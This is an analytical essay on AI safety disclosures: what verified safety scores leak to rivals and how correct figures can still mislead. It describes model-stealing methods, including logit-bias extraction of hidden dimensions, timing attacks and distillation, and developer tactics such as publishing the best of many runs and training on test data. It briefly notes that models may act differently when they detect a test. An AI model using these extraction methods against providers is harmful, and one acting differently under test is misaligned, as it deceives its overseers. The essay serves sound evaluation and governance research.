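A plot can reveal much more about how a model was trained than its final score can. On a set of house-number photographs, the optimiser could be identified from t-SNE plots 97.4% of the time. The score alone would probably have been little help, because models trained with the two optimisers differed by less than one percentage point in average accuracy.

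These results are weak evidence about leading language models, because the attacker had advantages that a rival would lack. It knew what kind of images the target had trained on, and it knew that the answer was on a short list. When Zhang and colleagues trained the attack on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers, it identified the right model type only 22.9% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding about 110 shadow models trained on house numbers raised this to 60.3%. Training that many small image classifiers takes little compute, but training 110 leading language models to interpret a competitor's graph is impractical. A rival could train small language models instead, but it would have to assume that the same patterns hold at a much larger scale.

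Blurring the plot by moving its dots slightly at random offers limited protection. This cut the attack's accuracy at identifying the model type from 74.1% to 37.8% on the house numbers, but an attacker who had practised on blurred plots got back to 66.7%. The developer in the running case can leave such plots out, since nobody needs them to check a dangerous-answer rate.

### Estimating a model's size

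Rivals can estimate a model's size without its developer's help. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asks models obscure factual questions, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out the answer by reasoning, so it must have stored the fact. Earlier research suggests that models store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts is probably larger.

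Li put about 1,300 such questions to 93 open-weight models of known size and fitted a line:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

Here $A$ is the share of questions the model gets right, averaged over seven levels of obscurity, and $N$ is its number of parameters in billions. The slope $\alpha$ was 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Li estimates a secret model's size by measuring its score and solving for $N$.

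The estimates are rough. A five-point difference in the score changes the estimated size by a factor of $10^{0.05/0.159} \approx 2$. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li left each open-weight model out of the fit in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two, but a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA model was estimated at about 490 billion.

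Refusals can distort the result badly. This method estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 236 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of its estimate for Opus 4.5. Li doesn't conclude that the model shrank, because the later versions decline to answer far more often and the method can't distinguish refusals from missing knowledge. The estimates for models that refuse often are therefore lower bounds. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also estimates only a lower bound, using how well a model continues passages from classics and religious texts that almost every developer's training data contain.

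Price and speed also give clues to a model's size, because a larger model costs more to run and usually takes longer to generate each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has used them to estimate size. According to Li, this method is more precise than the knowledge test, but its estimates are still uncertain by at least a factor of two. Speed also depends on the chips, the number of requests a server handles at once and the precision of the weights, and a company can set its price well above or below its costs.

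Estimating training compute is harder still. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter in use per token of training text. If an outsider guessed that a model used 100 billion parameters per token and had trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. But if the parameter count could be off by a factor of 3.2 either way, the true figure could be anywhere from about $4 \times 10^{24}$ to $4 \times 10^{25}$, even if the token count was right. The outsider couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$. Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to estimate because knowledge tracks the total number of parameters, while compute depends on the number in use. A developer's yes/no answer about the threshold would therefore give the public, and rivals, information they can't easily find for themselves.

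### What a safety score adds

A dangerous-answer rate would hardly improve any of these estimates, because models of very different sizes can have the same rate of 2%. A rival might learn from the rate that a competitor's safety training works well, but not how the competitor does that training.

Dangerous-capability scores are more informative because scores on different tests of ability tend to rise and fall together. A rival can therefore infer something about a model's general strength, and perhaps its size, from its score for pathogen knowledge. If the model is for sale, though, a rival can already run hundreds of ordinary tests on it, and one more score would mostly repeat their results.

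A rival could learn something new from the same score if the developer uses the model only internally. Outsiders can't query such a model, so the summary may be their only evidence of how capable it is, or even that it exists. This makes summaries about internal models more commercially sensitive, but also more valuable to the public, which has no other way to learn about the risk.

### Recovering part of a model from its probabilities

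In 2024, two groups showed that APIs were revealing exact facts about secret models. Both used the way a language model turns its internal calculation into a choice of token. Near the end of the calculation, the model holds a list of $d$ numbers, $h$. Its final layer, a table of weights $W$, turns them into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The hidden dimension, $d$, is the model's width. It is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently. If $d$ were 2, every list of 100,000 logits would be a mixture of the same two lists, so anyone who had collected two different lists could build every later one from them. With a real model, an outsider collects lists for different prompts until new ones can be built from those already collected. The number of lists needed to build the rest is the hidden dimension.

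No commercial API showed all the logits, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number that a customer could add to the logit of any chosen token, for example to stop the model from using a word. By adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, the researchers pushed them into the top five beside the token that was normally the likeliest. If $y_i$ is the log probability shown for a pushed token and $y_R$ the one shown for the usual favourite, then

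$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

If a rival adds a bias of 20 to one token's logit, and the log probabilities are then −0.5 for that token and −3 for the token that was most likely before the bias, the first token's logit is 2.5 higher with the bias and 17.5 lower without it. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives all the relative logits for one prompt.

For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimensions of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and recovered the weights of their final layers. The recovered weights were almost exact, but still multiplied by an unknown matrix. Finding the hidden dimension of a version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200. OpenAI confirmed that answer and asked the researchers not to publish it.

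The final layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues also tested their method on LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model whose final layer has $32{,}000 \times 8{,}192$ weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers below the final one.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published almost the same method that month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They used nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to estimate that its hidden dimension was between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought the true value was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. They doubted that knowing the hidden dimension would help a competitor improve its own model.

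Finlayson and colleagues preferred to treat the leak as a useful feature. The set of logit lists a model can produce works as a signature, and in tests with open-weight models it could distinguish successive versions of the same model. If the signature stays the same while the logits change, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes, the provider has probably retrained the final layer too. An auditor could have used this to check whether the model behind the 2% figure was still in service, but closing the leak to stop copiers also removes that check.

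### What providers changed, and what still leaks

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that most commercial providers now reveal the probability of only the token the model produced, and no longer let customers bias the logits. However, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's API as offering a logit bias and the log probability of the likeliest token.

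If a developer withholds probabilities but keeps the bias option, customers can still infer logits. A customer can raise one token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias needed reveals how far that token's logit was below the top one. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to fewer than four queries per logit. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use the rounding errors that occur when a computer adds the bias. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, they can recover the actual values of two logits, not just their difference, in at most 52 queries that return only a token. They tested this on 11 public models.

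Removing the bias option makes the attack far more expensive. Ellis and colleagues' attack, NightVision, uses prompts made of unlikely strings of symbols, which make the next token hard to predict, so the model produces a wide range of tokens. The attacker repeats each prompt up to a million times, keeps the tokens that appear for many different prompts, and analyses their probabilities much as the 2024 attacks did. Across 32 open-weight models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four.

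NightVision also measures how long a model takes to respond to long prompts. For a prompt of $\ell$ tokens, a model with $L$ layers takes a time of roughly

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where the attacker gets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by timing models of known design. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, this gave the number of layers and the parameter count with an average error of about 53%, even when the attacker already had the correct hidden dimension.

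The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. By comparison, Carlini and colleagues spent $200 on GPT-3.5. Ellis and colleagues ran the target models themselves and didn't test a secret commercial model, whose response times would also depend on unknown chips and other customers' traffic. A rival could roughly estimate the parameter count for much less money by asking the model trivia questions.

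None of these attacks uses a published score. The evidence supporting a score could reveal more to a rival than the score itself. For example, some replay checks use activation fingerprints, which come from the output end of the model, as logits do. A developer that keeps its weights secret should probably share these fingerprints only with an auditor.

### Copying a model from its answers

A rival who wants a model's abilities rather than its design can use distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Small classifiers are easy to copy this way. Wang and colleagues report that they could copy classifiers based on language models, with similar accuracy, by querying them on only 5% as many examples as they were trained on. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied three image classifiers using between 1,000 and 45,000 queries that returned only labels. They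 found that a well-equipped attacker could copy more accurate classifiers more faithfully.

Oliynyk and colleagues also reviewed 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers. Most of the methods worked even though the copy and the original had different architectures, which suggests that a copier doesn't need to know the original's design. If this also holds for language models, a developer that sells millions of answers gains little protection from keeping its model's hidden dimension secret. However, these experiments copied programs that choose among a few categories, and copying the full range of a chatbot's abilities takes far more data.

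In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By its count, MiniMax collected over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. These figures are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and they don't show how much the competitors' models improved as a result.

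Outsiders might find some independent evidence in disputes over distillation. Li compares how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions about rare facts. Separately trained models should seldom invent the same date for a museum, whereas related models do so more often. Li used this comparison to tell retrained models from lightly modified ones. The method would need further testing before anyone relied on it to prove distillation.

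If Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges is right and each answer had about 500 tokens, the three companies collected about 8 billion tokens of training text. A page with 50 safety scores contains no answers, so a rival can't use it to train a copy. Publishing a developer's answers to all 12,000 private AILuminate prompts in one language would release less than 0.1% as many answers as the three companies allegedly collected, but about 8% of DeepSeek's alleged share. Well-chosen answers can also be more useful for training than random ones. Proof bundles that expose answers therefore call for more caution than scores do, particularly when the answers show skilled work on long tasks.

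### Learning that something is possible

A score can still help a rival decide what to attempt. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It published test scores and a graph showing that accuracy rose with more computation in training and in answering, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek put a preview of a similar model online on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, it released the weights of the finished model, R1, with a paper explaining its training method. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of o1.

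The four-month lag between OpenAI's graph and DeepSeek's model doesn't show that DeepSeek learned the secret from the graph. DeepSeek had published work in early 2024 on training models by reward, so it may already have been heading in the same direction. OpenAI had also put o1-preview on sale, which let rivals study its behaviour directly. Working out how much the published scores helped would require knowing when DeepSeek would have finished without them.

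Groups working on the same problem often reach the same result at about the same time. For example, the two papers on extracting logits both appeared in March 2024, and each describes the other as concurrent work. If one group had taken four months longer, its paper would have looked like a response to the other's.

The risk also varies between safety summaries. Reporting that a model gave dangerous answers to 2% of hazard prompts doesn't show rivals a new research direction. But reporting that a model can now carry out a week of AI research unaided might persuade a rival to spend heavily on the same goal, especially if nobody had shown before that it was possible. If the developer is about to release the model anyway, rivals learn this only a few weeks early, but they could learn it much earlier if the model is internal.

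### How to measure a copier's gain

The studies above measure what a copier can learn from plots, probabilities, timing and answers, but not what more they could learn from a safety summary if they already had all the public information. An experiment could measure this directly, using most of the plot study's design.

Researchers would train several hundred small language models, varying the choices that developers keep secret, such as the architecture, data mix and safety training method. They would test each model and prepare several packets about it. One packet would contain only what an API customer could learn, including ability scores. Another would add a page of safety scores, and a third would include those scores and the full answers from the safety tests. Teams or AI agents playing the copier would receive one packet per model, chosen at random, and assign a probability to each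 possible recipe.

If $K$ is the ordinary public information and $S$ the safety summary, the average gain in bits is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\text{true recipe} \mid K, S)}{p(\text{true recipe} \mid K)}\right]$$

A copier who raises the probability they assign to the true recipe from one in eight to one in four gains one bit of information. Duddu and Rao compare attacks with a similar measure, the fall in entropy, but here the measure would isolate what the summary contributes. The experiment would need about 390 guesses with each packet to detect a rise in correct guesses from 50% to 60% at the usual standards of statistical confidence.

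A second part of the experiment should have the copiers try to match the target model's abilities, since that is their final aim and guessing the recipe is only a step towards it. Each copier would get the same computing budget, and the researchers would compare how close the copiers came with and without the safety scores. To measure the value of knowing that something is possible, the researchers could offer the copiers several untried training methods and tell only some copiers that another team had achieved a high score, without saying how.

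Small models might not behave like leading ones, so the researchers should repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the gain grows or shrinks. If a page of safety scores gave copiers no measurable help at any size, developers would find it harder to cite competition as a reason for withholding one. If some scores did help, developers would know which ones to round, delay or give only to an auditor.

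## How a correctly verified figure can still mislead

A score can mislead the public even if it reveals nothing useful to rivals. A flawless proof may concern an integer approximation of the model, a test harness chosen to make the model look good, or a model that no customer uses. Suppose the developer in the running example has avoided these problems: customers use the committed model, the developer fixed the harness in advance, and a verifier has confirmed that the model gave ten dangerous answers to 500 prompts. Readers may still misinterpret the 2% rate.

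*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking research produced by AI, distinguishes the claim stated in words, the artefact that actually runs, and the verdict that the checking tool reports. A good tool makes the verdict on the artefact reliable, but no tool ensures that the artefact tests the claim. In a safety disclosure, the claim might be "our model rarely helps anyone do harm". The artefact is a program that gives the model 500 prompts and counts a judge's marks, and the verdict is "proof accepted". That verdict can be correct even if the program doesn't measure how often the model helps people do harm.

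### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers, let some developers keep the scores of their private variants out of the public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4.

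Even if the 27 versions are equally good, one of them will get lucky. When scores vary by chance around the same true value, the best of 27 lies on average about 2.0 standard errors from that value. (The best of ten lies 1.5 standard errors away, and the best of 100 lies 2.5.) If every version has a true dangerous-answer rate of 2%, a test with 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, so the lowest rate should be around

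$$2\% - 2.0 \times 0.63\% \approx 0.7\%$$

Counts of rare events are skewed, and an exact calculation puts the expected lowest score among the versions at 0.9%, or between four and five dangerous answers instead of ten. There is an 84% chance that at least one version scores 1% or lower. The developer could then publish a valid proof of that version's score, which would be about half the true rate.

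This assumes that the 27 results vary independently. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real gain would probably be smaller. But the developer can also choose among test settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI got scores between 74% and 80% from a single model by changing how it ran the test.

The remedy is to commit to the model and the test before each run and to log every run. The log would record the hash of the model, the hash of the test specification and the time before the run, and the result afterwards. As with missing proofs, a run without a result should count as a failure. An evaluator that keeps its test set private can count the runs itself, because nobody can run the test without the questions. If the developer has the questions, it can run the test privately as often as it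 likes without logging the runs.

A complete log lets readers use the extra runs. If the 27 versions really are equally good, a reader can average their results and get 2% with a standard error of 0.12 points. A verifier can also use the log to set a stricter standard. Normally, 300 safe answers in a row show with 95% confidence that a model's rate of unsafe answers is below 1%. But if 27 versions each have a rate of exactly 1%, there is a 74% chance that at least one gives 300 safe answers in a row. Requiring about 625 would lower that chance to 5%. The developer could also test the chosen version again on fresh prompts and publish that result, since luck in the first test doesn't affect the second.

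### Training on the test

A model can also do well because its training data contained the test. Suppose 375 of the 500 hazard prompts had leaked and the model had learned to refuse all of them. If it gave dangerous answers to 8% of the prompts it had not seen, it would answer ten of the remaining 125 dangerously, and its score would be exactly 2%. On a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is a safer error.

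*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of some models' scores came from questions that had leaked. The researchers studied four base models, which are language models that have not yet had training as chat assistants, on 20 public benchmarks. Their method had four steps:

1. They gave the model several solved examples and one test question.
2. They let it keep writing after its answer, up to a fixed limit.
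3. They searched the extra text for other questions from the same test that had not appeared in the input. A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with any options and the correct answer. Paraphrases didn't count.
4. They went back to the model's ordinary test results and marked every leaked question as wrong, whatever the model had answered. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

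Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one programming problem from a test and then wrote out the test's next four problems in order, including the original typo "examble". That is very hard to explain unless the model had trained on the test, though it doesn't show whether Baidu deliberately included the test in the training data.

| Base model | Reported average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
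| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the method assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question, so the 68.55 doesn't estimate its true ability. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, ERNIE's score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 after the researchers removed credit for the 80.1% of questions that had leaked. These figures imply it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. Its real ability at arithmetic is probably much closer to 86% than to 17%, although the strict matching rule may have missed some leaks among the other questions.

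Outsiders can run this check on a model they can download. It is much less useful for a secret model that they reach through a chat service, because such a model normally stops after its answer. The developer could search its own training data for the test questions, but outsiders would need one of the proofs about training data to believe the result.

### What a private test set costs

The usual remedy is a private test set, but it solves less of the problem than it seems to. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five routes by which a model can get a score without the ability that the test is meant to measure:

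- direct: the question itself is in the training data;
- derivative: the training data contain the document from which someone wrote the question;
- temporal: the model trained on later events that gave away the answer;
- distributional: the question is new but follows a familiar pattern;
- acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web.

Keeping the questions private closes only the direct route. Of the other four, the distributional route is probably the most important for a hazard test. A developer can't see AILuminate's private prompts, but it can train its model to refuse prompts that resemble the 12,000 public ones. The model may then do well on the private prompts but badly when real users phrase their requests differently.

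Angulo and colleagues address this by altering the questions without changing what they test, and publishing the scores on both versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* made a similar comparison using 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate dropped from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the modified ones. Familiarity with the original tasks may not explain the whole drop, because some of the modified tasks may have been harder.

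Hidden material can leak as well. The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 tasks whose grading rules it couldn't see. While solving nine of them, it mentioned a hidden rule that was in neither its instructions nor anything it had read during the task. Its predecessor did this once. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the counts are less certain than those for word-for-word matches.

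A leak during the test depends on the particular run, so the people who wrote the test can't rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues therefore want every published score to come with its own record of which groups of questions the testers used, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, what they did about contamination, and whether they generated fresh questions. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, and for a secret model it may often be the only honest one.

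The main drawback of private tests is that the public can't inspect the questions. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems, was public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applies this percentage to the whole benchmark, which overstates what the audit showed. OpenAI's report also describes leaked training data, with three leading models able to reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. Anyone could have repeated this audit because the problems were public. The Decoder reports that OpenAI is now building non-public tests, which outsiders won't be able to check for mistakes.

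An evaluator can restore some of this scrutiny by publishing old questions when it replaces them and letting a second organisation read the current ones. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail. The trail would contain audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of questions. An evaluator could publish most of this while keeping the questions private.

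### Assumptions that a dishonest developer can exploit

To build a technical verification scheme, researchers have to turn a complicated governance question into something a computer can calculate. *Don't Trust the Process*, by Paris, Moon and Guo, argues that existing schemes have a deeper problem because they share unexamined assumptions about how to do this, which lead to systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the loopholes, and the public ends up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it. This criticism comes partly from within the field, since Paris's doctoral research is mainly on using cryptography for such checks. The paper proposes combining technical and non-technical checks rather than abandoning verification.

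Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs both need someone to write the claim as a program, and that person decides what counts as dangerous. A developer could count an answer as dangerous only if it contained complete instructions for making a poison, so an answer with nine of the ten steps would pass. The attestation or proof would still be valid, and readers would notice the narrow definition only if they could see the rubric used to judge the answers. An auditor who reads the answers can object to the definition, but can publish the objection only if the developer's terms allow it.

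A verified figure can also mislead if the 500 prompts don't resemble what customers ask, and neither an enclave nor a proof can show that they do. This risk is small if an independent evaluator chose the prompts, but a developer could fill the test with requests that its model handles well. Committing to the prompts beforehand wouldn't prevent this. An auditor can ask who selected the prompts and why, but may get a false answer.

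Like auditors, readers of a proof or an attestation can mistake a sound result about one model for a verdict on the whole company. The criticism is therefore strong against enclaves and proofs used alone, and weaker against auditors, although auditors have their own problems of dependence and redaction.

It is harder to judge whether verification makes people too trusting. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same 2% figure, labeled "cryptographically verified" for only one of them, and asking each group how safe the model is. If the label made people think the model was safer, and not just that the figure was more reliable, that would support Paris and her co-authors.

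Some safety claims may be impossible to express as behavioural tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI laws now require, argues that governments increasingly ask for evidence of properties that current testing methods can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Models may also act differently when they detect a test, and no proof of computation can rule this out. A developer that responds to such a demand with a verified score has shown something easier to establish than what the law requires.

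A figure that was correct when the developer published it can also be wrong a few months later. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving each finding a validity period, after which nobody should rely on it without a new check, and withdrawing it earlier if the system changes. For the 2% figure, the period could end when the developer changes the model or its filters, or when someone publishes a new jailbreak that works against the system.

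### Disclosures that change nothing

A figure may be accurate, relevant and up to date and still make no difference. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that require developers to describe their training data: gaps in specification, enforcement and impact.

A specification gap means that the required disclosure can't achieve its stated purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data include personal information. If the answer is "yes", a woman still can't tell whether the model was trained on her blog. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a yes/no answer about one document. A developer that had committed to its dataset could in principle prove that answer without showing her the rest of the data.

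Disclosure requirements are hard to enforce when nobody can tell whether a disclosure is true. Outsiders can't check a data summary just by asking the model questions, because it may have memorised a document without ever reproducing it. Its answers also don't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. Shen and colleagues suggest that complaints from consumers, workers or data suppliers may be needed to prompt checks of such statements. It is also easier to confirm that a developer used the data on its list than to show that the list is complete.

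The methods in this field could close one part of the enforcement gap, but not the others. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, calls it a misconception that a public record of a model's data makes the model trustworthy. The data alone doesn't determine how the model will behave, because the training procedure matters too. The survey also considers it infeasible to check weights against a training process that involves randomness. This is too pessimistic if the developer makes its training exactly repeatable, as one team has done for a model with 7 billion parameters.

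An impact gap occurs when people receive accurate information and nothing changes. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found most people consider mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. They write about training data, but publishing a safety score can also have no effect. If a model's dangerous-answer rate rose from 2% to 6% and no customer left, no regulator asked questions and the developer kept its release date, publishing the rate would have achieved very little.

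The remedy is to decide beforehand who will act on the figure and what value will trigger action. A hospital's contract could let it stop using the model if the rate exceeded 3%, or a regulator could require a new review. This also helps with the specification gap, because someone who has to act on a figure has a reason to ask what it measures. But attaching consequences to a figure gives the developer a stronger motive to manipulate it, so it needs better verification than a figure nobody uses.

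### What a narrow check still rules out

Defenders of verification can accept most of these criticisms because they usually promise less than the critics assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, such as a test result, is true. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many possible agreements on AI without speculative advances, though some would first need large investments in equipment. That report is about whether states keep to agreed limits, which is often easier to define than whether a model is safe.

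A narrow check rules out some important lies. If a verifier has confirmed the 2%, the developer didn't invent the figure, drop the prompts with bad results or miscalculate the average. Without the check, a developer whose model gave dangerous answers to 20% of the prompts could report 2%.

Once a figure has been verified, the remaining ways to mislead are harder to use, and some have limited effect. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model with the same true failure rate and publishes the best score, while an independent evaluator draws 500 fresh prompts for each run. If the true rate is 4%, the chance that the best score is 2% or lower is 23%. At 6%, the chance is about 1 in 2,500, and at 20% it is practically zero. Selection can therefore make a bad rate look somewhat better, but it can't make a very dangerous model look safe on that test. Contamination and a lenient rubric have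 no such limit, so the evaluator also needs to control the questions and the scoring.

Paris and her co-authors could reply that a dishonest developer will cheat on whatever the check leaves out. That is likely, but cheating then takes more work and may leave evidence, such as hazard prompts in the training data or a strange definition in the rubric. An auditor with access to company records could find either more easily than a made-up number.

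This defence works only if the developer publishes the claim that the verifier checked, such as "On its only logged run, model 7f3a… gave dangerous answers to 10 of 500 plain English requests that an outside evaluator chose, according to the evaluator's published rubric." "Our model is 98% safe" is shorter and more impressive, but the verifier did not check that claim.
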